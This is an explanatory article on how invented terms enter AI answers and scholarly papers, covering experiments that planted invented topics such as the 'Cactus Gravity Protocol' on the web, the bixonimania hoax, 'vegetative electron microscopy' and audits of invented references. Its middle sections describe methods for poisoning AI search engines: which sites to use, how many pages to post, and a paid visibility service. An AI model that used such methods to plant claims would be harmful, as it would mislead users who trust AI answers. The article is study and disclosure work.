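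*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) explains that the weak point is h, the unassisted frequency, which nobody has been able to observe since ChatGPT's release. The podcast results make h harder to estimate. Authors who have picked up a model's words and now write them unaided would raise the count, while authors who avoid those words would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller than the effect of direct editing, and their estimate is in line with a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of researchers reported using models for writing help.

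In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) caution that word counts cannot distinguish text that a model wrote from text that it edited, or from text by people who have adopted the style. They also found that words typical of LLM text increasingly appear together. In biomedical papers, the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. Machine editing would produce this pattern, because a model can add several of these words in one pass.

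The use of LLM-associated words also changes quickly. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) tracked 80 words in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. But 30 of the 80 words became less common in 2025, and "delve" fell from 4.9% of articles to 2.1% in one year. A sudden rise in a word's use is therefore poor evidence that the word will last, even when it appears in thousands of papers by different authors.

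Bekkerman and colleagues argue that all this has changed science very little so far. Of the 14,484 common English words they examined, 796 surged after 2022, 71 rose and then fell, and 199 declined, which is slightly over a thousand words out of the millions in their collection. Most other trends, including those in the variety of vocabulary and the structure of papers, continued much as before. Biomedical papers seemed to be converging on the same topics, but much of the convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles, which had made the papers' subjects look more alike than they were.

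Both findings can be true, because an author can have a model polish every paragraph without changing the subject, the method or the technical terms. The study is less informative about new terms because its word list came from the 20,000 most common words in English, which would not have included a newly coined term. Averages over millions of papers would also hide a phrase that had spread through a few hundred papers in one small field.

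### From wording to belief

People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of this effect. In a typical study, participants rate how true trivia statements seem, and later rate a second list that repeats some of them. On average, participants rated repeated statements as truer than they had the first time, and truer than new statements. A common explanation is that people process familiar statements more easily and mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

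The effect applies to statements rather than terms, but pages that spread a term also make statements about it, such as "doctors recommend Ulvexa." A reader who sees the same statement on five pages may find it more believable.

Models can also influence people's opinions as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant set to suggest text favouring one side. Those with the assistant argued for its side more often, and their answers to a survey also leaned towards it. This is closer to a framing than the synonyms in the picture game were, because the participants already knew the subject and the assistant changed which considerations came up as they wrote. The survey came immediately after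 the writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

These experiments measured participants' word choices, judgements of truth and own opinions, but not apparent consensus, which is a belief about what other people think. A person can say "delve" without accepting any new idea, and can change their mind about social media without supposing that everyone else has too. To test for apparent consensus, researchers could show people an invented term on several pages and then ask how many specialists they think use it.

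## Experiments that planted invented terms on the web

Readers can come across invented terms in the responses of AI answer engines and may mistake them for accepted ones. In 2026, two research groups measured how readily these engines repeat such terms. Each group invented topics, published pages about them on the open web and then asked commercial engines about them. Both groups had ChatGPT draft the pages and had people check or edit every one, so the text was largely machine-written.

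### Fifty-six invented topics

Guerra and colleagues used the supplement Ulvexa only as an illustration. They chose the topics they planted from 90 short ideas in business, health, law, politics and technology. They asked ChatGPT for everything it could find on each idea and kept those for which a web search turned up little or nothing. They also dropped ideas that might harm someone who came across them, such as a made-up medical regimen, which left 56.

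One of the 56 topics was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly spaces where sensors, tracking and automated decisions are switched off. It sounds like a phrase a privacy campaigner might use, and most readers could guess what it means. Each topic had a single page of 700 to 1,000 words containing several markers, which are distinctive phrases or numbers that researchers invent so that they can trace their later reuse. An engine that repeats a marker has almost certainly taken it from the page.

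The researchers varied how easily search engines could find the pages. They put 20 on a website more than six years old, 21 on new sites that they reported to Google, and the other 15 on new sites that they left search engines to find unaided. Twenty-five days after publication, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions about each topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 responses.

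Planted content appeared in 156 of the responses, or 31%. In 144 responses the engine repeated the content and linked to the page, in five it repeated the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the page among its sources. Before any pages went up, two of the researchers had asked ChatGPT neutral questions about 23 of the topics. It denied 17 of the topics and related the other six to existing ideas, adding unsupported claims in three cases. These claims did not include the content the researchers later traced.

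The choice of website made the largest difference. Planted content appeared in 56% of responses about topics on the established site, 29% of those about topics on the new sites reported to Google, and none of the 135 about topics on the remaining sites. The page on algorithmic sanctuary zones was in this last group, and none of the nine responses about the term used it. It was the only page that defined the term, but the engines could not find it. By contrast, the "Mandate Skew Index", an invented measure of the gap between vote share and governing power, had a page on the established site, and content from that page appeared in seven of the nine responses about the term. The sites differed in age, reputation and how search engines indexed them, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered most.

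### New terms and other data voids

The 56 topics covered the five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd described. The counts in this table are totals of the results that Guerra and colleagues report for each topic.

| Kind of data void | Example from the experiment | Responses with planted content | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at an air show are always red | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 (1.55 to 8.25) |
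| New term | Mandate Skew Index | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 (0.79 to 1.77) |
| Outdated term with a new meaning | Heart balm actions | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 (0.72 to 1.68) |
| Unfamiliar name for a known idea | "Negotiated Guilt Resolution" for plea bargaining | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 (0.50 to 1.11) |
| Loaded question | Why governments use 5G towers to push people into the countryside | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.45) |

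The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 31% corresponds to odds of 0.31/0.69, or about 0.45. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. Guerra and colleagues compared each kind of void with the average of all five, using a statistical model that adjusted for website, engine, tone and subject area.

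The odds ratio for new terms was 1.19. If planted content about an average topic appeared in 31% of responses, that ratio would raise the share to about 35% for new terms. The interval around the ratio corresponds to a range of 26% to 44%, so new terms may have had anything from a small disadvantage to a sizeable advantage. Only breaking news and loaded questions differed reliably from the average. The researchers suspect that engines favour recent material and become more cautious when a question sounds conspiratorial, but they did not test either explanation.

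New terms had no clear advantage, but every topic in the experiment was a data void, so the average topic also had few competing pages. The ratio of 1.19 therefore compares new terms with other voids, not with well-covered subjects. Guerra and colleagues did not compare voids with well-covered subjects. They explain that doing so would require topics that are alike in everything but coverage, because success varied widely even among their voids. For example, two outdated terms had pages on the established website. "Heart balm actions", an old name for lawsuits over emotional harm, appeared with its invented new meaning in seven of nine responses, while a supposed revival of infrared file transfer between phones appeared in none.

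Page style seemed to matter little. Forty-six pages had features that earlier research associates with citation by AI engines, such as statistics and links to sources, and ten did not. Guerra and colleagues found no difference between the two groups, although they could rule out only large effects. In a separate analysis of difficult questions that real websites could answer, they found that ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve pages with these features. The features may help a page more when other pages also answer the question.

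### Warnings in the answers

An engine that repeats an invented claim can still protect the reader by expressing doubt, for example by adding that it found only one source. Guerra and colleagues found some expression of doubt in 40 (26.8%) of the 149 responses that repeated planted content. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 responses, gave no warning.

Engines added a warning to 18 of the 44 answers that repeated planted content in reply to a sceptical question, compared with 8 of the 50 that did so in reply to a neutral one. The planted content appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions and 31% of responses to neutral ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who asks what a term means, with no reason to doubt it, is therefore less likely to be warned.

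The words in the question may matter more than its tone. When the researchers added two more phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the share of responses with planted content rose from 31% to 39%. Someone who has learned more of a seller's vocabulary may therefore get more of the seller's material when trying to check it.

### An invented concept and a familiar debate

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, compared an invented concept with an opinion on a subject people were already discussing. They used ten engines: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI search and six Chinese services, including DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi.

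The researchers first asked each engine 120 ordinary questions to learn which websites it tends to cite. The 20 most cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu. Many of the frequently cited sites let ordinary users publish. In April 2026, the researchers posted 27 articles on nine of these sites, one per site on each of three topics.

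The invented concept was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". According to the articles, a fictitious research institute had found that the protocol cut bubble formation in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated weightlessness. The opinion was about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and its articles quoted a statistic from an invented report. The third topic was a fictitious keyboard. The researchers asked every engine five questions a day about each topic for a week.

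| Planted topic | Engines that cited it | Responses citing it after the first citation | Responses repeating a marker after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (62.9%) | 66 of 205 (32.2%) |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (4.7%) |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (18.8%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |

For the percentages in the table, Liu and colleagues counted responses for each engine and topic from the day the engine first cited a planted article, and left out engines that never cited one, because they wanted to see how engines treat a page once they have found it. Someone who asked one of the ten engines a question at a random time that week would have been much less likely to see the planted material than in the responses counted in the table. Over the full seven days and all three topics, engines cited a planted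 article in 176 of 1,004 responses (17.5%) and repeated a marker in 75 (7.5%).

The contrast between the topics does not depend on the shorter count. If each topic accounted for about a third of the 1,004 responses, engines cited planted articles in roughly 39% of all answers about the concept and 5% of those about the opinion.

Some responses cited an article without including its content. After Perplexity first cited an article about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, it cited such an article in 37% of its responses but never repeated a marker. Doubao repeated a marker in 66% of its responses. The links in an answer therefore don't reliably show how much of it came from a particular page.

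### Competition for the question

A lack of competing pages would explain the contrast well. Only the planted pages use the phrase "Cactus Gravity Protocol", so an engine that searches for it will find those pages or nothing. A question about junior programmers matches the handful of planted articles and many more pages by other people. This would give a new term an advantage over a new framing of a familiar subject. The programmer articles are the closest either experiment came to planting a framing, although they promoted a prediction and a statistic rather than a new choice of words.

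Liu and colleagues do not claim to have shown that competition was the cause. The topics differed in subject, in the amount of existing material and in what the questioner wanted to know, and the researchers say they cannot separate these influences. The 95% intervals for the two citation rates are far apart (56% to 69% for the concept and 12% to 28% for the opinion), but they cover only repeated answers about one topic of each type. A different debate, or a less memorable name than "Cactus Gravity Protocol", might have given quite different figures.

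The keyboard was as new as the protocol, but only three engines cited it, so novelty alone cannot explain the results. The difference may be partly due to the questions. Those about the protocol started with what it was, while those about the keyboard covered whether it suited a particular use, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. Engines can draw on plenty of real keyboards when they advise a buyer. If so, a new name helps more when people ask about the name itself than when they ask a practical question that other pages can also answer.

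Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics, including a television show, a bookstore, a toy and an abstract concept. They published three posts about each and asked all ten engines about them every day for a week. Over the whole week, engines cited a planted post in 680 of the 2,100 responses (32.4%) and repeated a marker in 604 (28.8%). The comparable figures from the first experiment were 17.5% and 7.5%. The second experiment's rates were higher partly because none of the ten topics was an existing debate and because the researchers used the sites that had worked best the first time.

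Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the engines seem to have misread. The next lowest citation rates were about 22% for a smart door latch and 23% for the toy, compared with 36% for the abstract concept and 58% for a photography project. The three physical products did worst, which is consistent with the keyboard's results, but ten topics are too few to establish a pattern. Because all ten were invented, the results also don't show how new terms compare with contested subjects.

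Planted material can get into AI-generated reports even on topics that already have coverage. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated common searches, such as those for restaurants or antivirus software. AI research agents mentioned a planted recommendation in 38% to 51% of reports when their search returned the text it was planted in.

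### More pages and deleted pages

Guerra and colleagues planted only one page per topic. They expect that several pages on different sites would do better, partly because the pages would seem to confirm one another. Liu and colleagues tested part of this idea by publishing between one and 20 articles about each of six invented pieces of equipment, all on the same website. They asked the ten engines five questions about each piece. The topic with one article received 24 citations, and those with 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 articles received 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128. Citations rose from about one for every two answers to more than two per answer.

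One team wrote all 20 articles, so the extra links added no evidence that the equipment existed. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of repetition, because the topics with different numbers of articles also covered different equipment and had different publication dates. Some engines cited the topics with the most articles less than those with fewer, and ChatGPT cited none of the six topics. Nobody has measured whether engines give fewer warnings when several planted pages agree.

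The choice of website mattered more than the number of pages. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five little-visited travel destinations, giving each pair the same structure but conflicting details. They put one article of each pair on a site that engines often cited and the other on a site that engines rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The researchers then added more articles to the less-cited sites. The most successful of these sites needed 20 articles before any engine cited one, and a self-hosted site with 40 articles received no citations within a week. This agrees with what happened to algorithmic sanctuary zones. One page on an often-cited site can be enough to get a term into an answer, when dozens of pages on obscure sites may not be.

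Taking pages down did not immediately remove them from the answers. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles from their first experiment after eleven days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol throughout, and several other engines did so occasionally. Users who followed those citations could not have checked the source. Citations of the programmer articles had stopped by the first day after the deletion. The engines may have been using saved copies or an outdated index. Four days is too short to show how long a deleted term can last.

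The researchers found 13 firms that offer to make clients more visible in AI answers, and paid one of them $14 to publicise an invented scientific technique called "PedoSAT". The firm had 13 posts online within half an hour. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of them and repeated markers that had not appeared in any engine's answers before the purchase. The link led to an ordinary-looking post, and nothing in the answer indicated that somebody had paid for it. This was one purchase and one engine, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often.

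### From an answer to a term in use

Both teams asked about invented terms by name. Guerra and colleagues assumed the user had already heard the term, as the parent in the forum had heard of Ulvexa. They did not test broad questions such as which supplements are safe for children. We therefore don't know whether an engine would mention the Cactus Gravity Protocol when an engineer asked how to prevent bubbles in a fuel tank. That would do more to establish the term, because it would introduce it to people who had never heard of it.

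The researchers also wrote all the questions, and no ordinary users read the answers. A citation shows that an engine selected a page, but not that anyone believed it. Guerra and colleagues counted a response as a success even if it expressed doubt about the planted page's content or only listed the link. Liu and colleagues state that they did not measure persuasion. A user might accept a confident definition of the Mandate Skew Index, or might follow the link and find that only one website mentions it.

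The exact rates will probably change as companies update their engines, as Liu and colleagues expect. To avoid planting anything dangerous, Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance and politics, while Guerra and colleagues kept to harmless claims in health and politics. Engines may have stricter safeguards for subjects where a false answer could do serious harm, so the results apply best to harmless-sounding terms that readers have little reason to question.

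Neither team measured whether other writers took up the planted terms. Liu and colleagues watched for people resharing their material so that they could step in, but they do not report how often it happened. Guerra and colleagues took their pages offline when the experiment ended. These precautions protected the public, but they also cut short any spread of the terms from an engine's answer to a blog and then to a paper. Researchers who want to observe those later steps have to follow terms that stayed in circulation, such as "bixonimania", an invented skin disease. Futurism reports that other academic papers went on to cite the fake studies about it.

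## Traced cases of nonsense terms in research papers

Bixonimania is one of the few nonsense terms that people have traced from their origins into peer-reviewed papers. Another is "vegetative electron microscopy", the name of a laboratory technique that does not exist. Dated pages document most of the steps in both cases, but some of the links between the steps are guesses, which later accounts often repeat as facts.

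### A disease with a known inventor

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students where chatbots get their information. In March 2024, she and her team began writing about it on the blogging site Medium. They followed two blog posts with two preprints, which are research reports posted online before peer review.

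The first preprint was *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024). The server Preprints.org received it on April 15 and approved it ten days later. Its listed authors, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, do not exist. The paper describes a rare pink discoloration of the eyelids, supposedly linked to blue light, and a program that detects the condition with 92% accuracy. The results section includes the words "this entire paper is made up". The invented authors thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on board the USS Enterprise.

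The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on May 6. It reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", paid for by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. A specialist would also have noticed that the "blue light" in both preprints has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and that the trial's participants had skin types such as Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI.

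The clearest admissions are in the body of the preprints. The fact-checking network SEE Check reported that the first paragraph stated that the disease did not exist, but neither preprint opens that way. Someone who read only the first preprint's abstract would have been told that bixonimania affects about 1 in 90,000 people. Both reference lists also include earlier studies of bixonimania, which cannot be real, so the disease seemed to have a literature as soon as the first preprint appeared. One entry leads to the team's own blog.

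A person invented the disease, but a chatbot may have drafted some of the text. The Medium account was called "gptmanuscript", and the second preprint invites researchers to "delve deeper".

Chatbots soon began using the term. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several answers that *Nature* had collected for its April 2026 report on the experiment. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

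Osmanovic Thunström had planned the experiment around training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that many language models learn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and that she expected anything in the archive to reappear in their answers. But Copilot and Gemini almost certainly found the pages by searching the web, because they were describing the disease within seven weeks of the first blog post, and a company usually needs months to train and release a model. These early answers are therefore better evidence about retrieval than about training.

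Osmanovic Thunström also described symptoms to a chatbot without naming the disease. It would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies. If she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, it would move on to other pigmentation problems and eventually to bixonimania. A chatbot can therefore introduce an invented term to someone who has never heard of it, a possibility that the researchers who planted terms such as the Cactus Gravity Protocol had not tested. She does not say how many conversations it took.

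### From the preprint to a journal

On November 27, 2024, the term bixonimania appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients in India with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). The study found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

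The sentence placed the disease in an existing medical classification, as a form of a real condition. It also added the claim that further research on the mechanism is under way, whereas the preprint says that such research is warranted. A reader of *Cureus* would have gathered that other scientists were already working on bixonimania.

We don't know how the reference got into the paper. Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that the authors "probably asked AI" for rare conditions to include, checked that the reference looked legitimate and did not read it. The same article elsewhere states as fact that they used AI, but its only support is her guess. The authors could also have found the preprint with an ordinary search for dark circles and blue light.

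The bixonimania preprint was a real document at a working address, so checking that the reference existed would not have exposed the problem. Somebody had to read the preprint to find out that the disease was made up. Such a check can catch a different problem, which is that some authors cite papers that don't exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an audit that flagged thousands of suspected cases.

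*Cureus* retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the retraction. *Nature* published its report on April 7. On April 10, Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint after 23 months online. The server now lists it as *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) because of "fabricated and non-authentic content".

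Osmanovic Thunström says the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because it had now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but she does not report comparing answers from before and after the paper. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the report in *Nature*. A search for the word now brings up articles about the hoax, including one on Wikipedia, so the data void that made the experiment possible no longer exists.

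### A phrase without an inventor

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense term that was created by accident. Scanning electron microscopy is a common way to photograph very small structures, but there is no vegetative kind. A Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater and pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, then searched Google Scholar and found several more papers with the phrase, most of them by authors from Iran.

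The table lists the steps reconstructed by the news site Retraction Watch and by Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*.

| Date | Step | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 1950s | A scan of a two-column page joins "vegetative" to "electron microscopy" | Machine | The scans exist, but their influence on later papers is inferred |
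| 2017 and 2019 | Two Iranian papers use the phrase in English captions and abstracts | Person or translation software | The papers exist, but the mistranslation is inferred |
| Around 2020 | GPT-3 learns the phrase | Machine | Tests show that it knew the phrase, but the source is inferred |
| 2022 | The wastewater paper appears | Authors, perhaps with software | The paper exists, but nobody knows how the phrase got into it |
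| February 2024 | An Elsevier journal publishes the phrase, which its editor later defends | Authors and editor | The paper and the defence are documented |
| April 2025 | Google Scholar lists 22 papers | Various authors | The count is documented |

Magazinov proposed that the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scanning error. In a 1959 bacteriology article, a phrase about the "vegetative cell wall" appears in the left column, level with "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the columns joins "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues found the same error in two scanned papers from the 1950s.

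Reddit users proposed the other explanation, and readers repeated it in the comments under Retraction Watch's article. In Persian script, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot. An author, a typist or a translation program could have confused the two, and nobody has established which.

The Persian explanation accounts for more of the evidence. It explains why so many of the authors were Iranian and why the phrase appeared in their descriptions of microscopy. When the publisher MDPI corrected one of the papers, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning". The papers from 2017 and 2019 also predate GPT-3, so that model can't have introduced the phrase. One commenter found a 2020 paper with the phrase in the web version of its abstract but not in the PDF, as one would expect if someone had translated the abstract separately.

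The scanning error doesn't explain any of this, but it could still have helped a language model learn the phrase. The two explanations are compatible, and Snoswell and colleagues accept both.

### What the models had learned

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers and recorded how the models continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. A version of GPT-3.5 assigned the nonsense phrase 2.2 times the probability of its next most likely continuation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still made the error. They compared what is publicly known about each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They could not confirm this, because OpenAI and many other developers do not publish details of their training data.

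Unlike the early answers about bixonimania, these completions did not depend on a web search, so they show that the models had learned the phrase. But because the researchers supplied text that already led towards it, the completions do not show that a model would have offered the phrase to a scientist who asked for help describing an ordinary microscope. A fairer test would ask a model to edit or translate methods sections that correctly say "scanning" and count how often it changes the word.

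The step from models back to papers is therefore the least certain. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, after GPT-3 had learned it, and Magazinov suspects that authors took it from machine-written text and then copied one another. But authors could also have kept making the Persian mistake, or copied earlier papers without using a model. The wastewater paper was already in print when the chemist commented on it, in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so if a language model wrote the phrase, it must have been an earlier one.

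The 22 papers are also not all independent sources. The retracted wastewater paper and the one that MDPI corrected share an author, and Magazinov traces many of the others to the same network. Nicholas Wise, a University of Cambridge researcher, found that the wastewater paper matched a 2022 advertisement in Persian that offered authorship for sale. Retraction Watch calls an odd phrase like the one in these papers a "fingerprint", a sign that a paper may have come from a paper mill, a business that produces fake research for paying authors.

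### A meaning supplied afterwards

The February 2024 paper, in the Elsevier journal *Industrial Crops and Products*, reported using vegetative electron microscopy to study cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. When Retraction Watch asked about the phrase, an Elsevier spokesperson said the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that this would make bacterial cellulose a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

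The editor's reply brought the phrase closer to being established than any of the 22 papers had, because it gave the phrase a definition from someone with authority in the field. A stable meaning is one of the things that separates a term from a string of words, and a later author could have quoted this one in good faith. The editor had done much the same as the chatbot that invented a medieval history for "afearance", apparently because he assumed that a phrase in a published paper must mean something.

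The definition was also unnecessary. If the instrument was a scanning electron microscope, the technique already had an exact and familiar name, "scanning electron microscopy". Nobody has described a case in which "vegetative electron microscopy" helped scientists distinguish one method from another.

### Synonyms made by software

Other nonsense terms come from programs that replace words with synonyms. An author who has copied a passage can run it through such a program to evade plagiarism detectors. The program changes technical terms too, so "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and two colleagues named these substitutions "tortured phrases" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

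A person decides to disguise the text, software generates the phrase, and a person submits the result. Usually only the published phrase is documented. Authors seldom admit to using the software, so investigators infer the rest from the phrase itself, since no fluent writer would choose "counterfeit consciousness" unaided.

Cabanac developed the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches for such phrases. According to Retraction Watch, it checks 130 million articles every week with nine detectors. Some look for tortured phrases, while others look for known fingerprints or signs that the authors misused a chatbot. Cabanac has published a list of 78 papers that the program flagged in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, the journal that published the wastewater paper. The program flagged them for various reasons, so not all of them necessarily contain tortured phrases.

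The Screener depends on the same odd phrases turning up in many papers. Two authors who have never read each other's work can both get "counterfeit consciousness" by putting "artificial intelligence" through the same paraphrasing program. This is an early example of what could happen if many writers relied on one chatbot for their wording.

Tortured phrases are unlikely to become accepted vocabulary, however, because each one replaces a term that specialists already know, and most readers can tell something is wrong. "Vegetative electron microscopy" and bixonimania had a better chance because they seemed to name something the reader had not heard of.

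### How well correction worked

Both cases can be seen as successes. A chemist spotted the nonsense phrase, volunteers traced it, and publishers retracted one paper and corrected at least two. *Cureus* retracted the paper on dark circles, and chatbots stopped telling people to worry about bixonimania. If nobody had checked, citation laundering could have gone further, with later authors citing the *Cureus* paper instead of the preprint.

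But these corrections came late, and mostly from outside the system that was supposed to prevent the errors. Reviewers and editors at several journals had approved papers containing the nonsense phrase before a pseudonymous commenter objected. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper more than a year after that comment. In early 2025, Retraction Watch reported that no other paper containing the phrase had been retracted. Preprints.org withdrew the second bixonimania preprint only after *Nature* had reported that it was fake.

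The wastewater retraction was mainly about problems other than the phrase. Springer Nature's concerns about a group of articles included compromised peer review and irrelevant references, as well as nonstandard wording. The nonsense term was a clue to these more serious problems. An editor who had quietly replaced "vegetative" with "scanning" would have removed the clue without fixing them.

Automatic screening finds phrases already recognised as nonsense faster, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, it can't find errors that nobody has discovered yet. It can also cast suspicion on the wrong people. Screening tools now flag "vegetative electron microscopy" as a possible sign of AI-generated text, but the Iranian researchers who used the phrase in 2017 and 2019 may simply have trusted a bad translation.

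Retracting a paper does not remove a nonsense phrase from a model that has already learned it. Snoswell and colleagues note that a company could filter the phrase out of its training data, but a simple filter would also remove the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

### The cases nobody caught

Both terms were unusually easy to recognise as nonsense. Retraction Watch remarks that "vegetative electron microscopy" would have struck even a non-scientist as strange. The inventor of bixonimania knew what to look for and wanted people to find out that it was made up. A more sensible-sounding term, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", might have passed without comment. Nobody would have a reason to trace a term that named a real phenomenon, had a plausible definition and appeared in a paper with no jokes in the acknowledgements.

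The known cases are subject to selection bias because they include only the terms that people caught, so they can't show how many other terms went unnoticed. Two known cases would suggest a total of about four if people notice half of the nonsense terms that enter the literature, but about 2,000 if they notice one in a thousand.

The bias also works in the other direction, because journals do not normally publish what they reject. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that other authors had probably cited her preprints in manuscripts and that she hoped reviewers had stopped them. Those rejections would be evidence that peer review works. Calculating a failure rate from the *Cureus* paper would require knowing how many similar papers were rejected.

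Tests with a fixed set of claims avoid part of this problem because researchers count both failures and successes. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises one such test, which Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They put 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models and found that the models' safeguards did not reliably distinguish true medical claims from fabricated ones written in clinical language. This makes it less likely that the chatbots' answers about bixonimania were a fluke. The test could not measure how often such answers end up in research papers, because no authors or reviewers took part.

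Twenty-two papers is about one for every six million articles that the Problematic Paper Screener goes through, so the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has had almost no effect on scientific writing as a whole. But a student who searched for it on Google Scholar in 2024 would have seen a page or two of results from real journals, nearly all of them using the phrase as if it named an ordinary technique.

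## Counts of invented references and authors in the scholarly record

Nobody knows how many nonsense terms have gone unnoticed in research papers. Invented references are easier to count, because it is possible to check whether a cited paper exists. Language models often invent references when people ask for sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models invented between 11% and 57% of the references they supplied. Authors may remove many of these before publishing, and several research groups have counted how many remain.

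An invented reference can make an invented term look established. Suppose a paper mentions "algorithmic sanctuary zones", one of the terms that Guerra and colleagues planted, and cites a 2019 article by Smith that does not exist. A reader would conclude that Smith was using the term in 2019, before ChatGPT could have coined it, and that a journal had accepted it. Two or three more such references would make the term seem to have a literature. Anyone who looked up the bixonimania preprint cited in *Cureus* could read it and discover the joke, but there is no Smith article to read, and someone who can't find it may assume that their library doesn't subscribe to the journal.

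### An audit of 111 million references

The largest count is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

A program looked up each title in two large catalogues of research, allowing for small differences in wording, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers searched for these on Google Scholar.

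Some real papers are missing from every catalogue, so a reference with no match could still be real. The researchers treated the share of unmatched references before late 2022, which had been fairly stable, as the normal error rate and counted only the increase above it as invented. For example, if 5 references in 1,000 had no match before ChatGPT and 9 in 1,000 had none afterwards, the estimate would be 4 invented references in 1,000. This method estimates how many references models invented but does not identify which ones.

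By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. That came to about 12,700 invented references in one month. Zhao and colleagues assumed the trend would continue to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 for 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they had checked a 10% sample and scaled up the result.

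The researchers call their estimate conservative, partly because they looked only for titles that don't exist. They also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented reference that many authors had copied could pass this test, so they may have missed the invented references that spread furthest.

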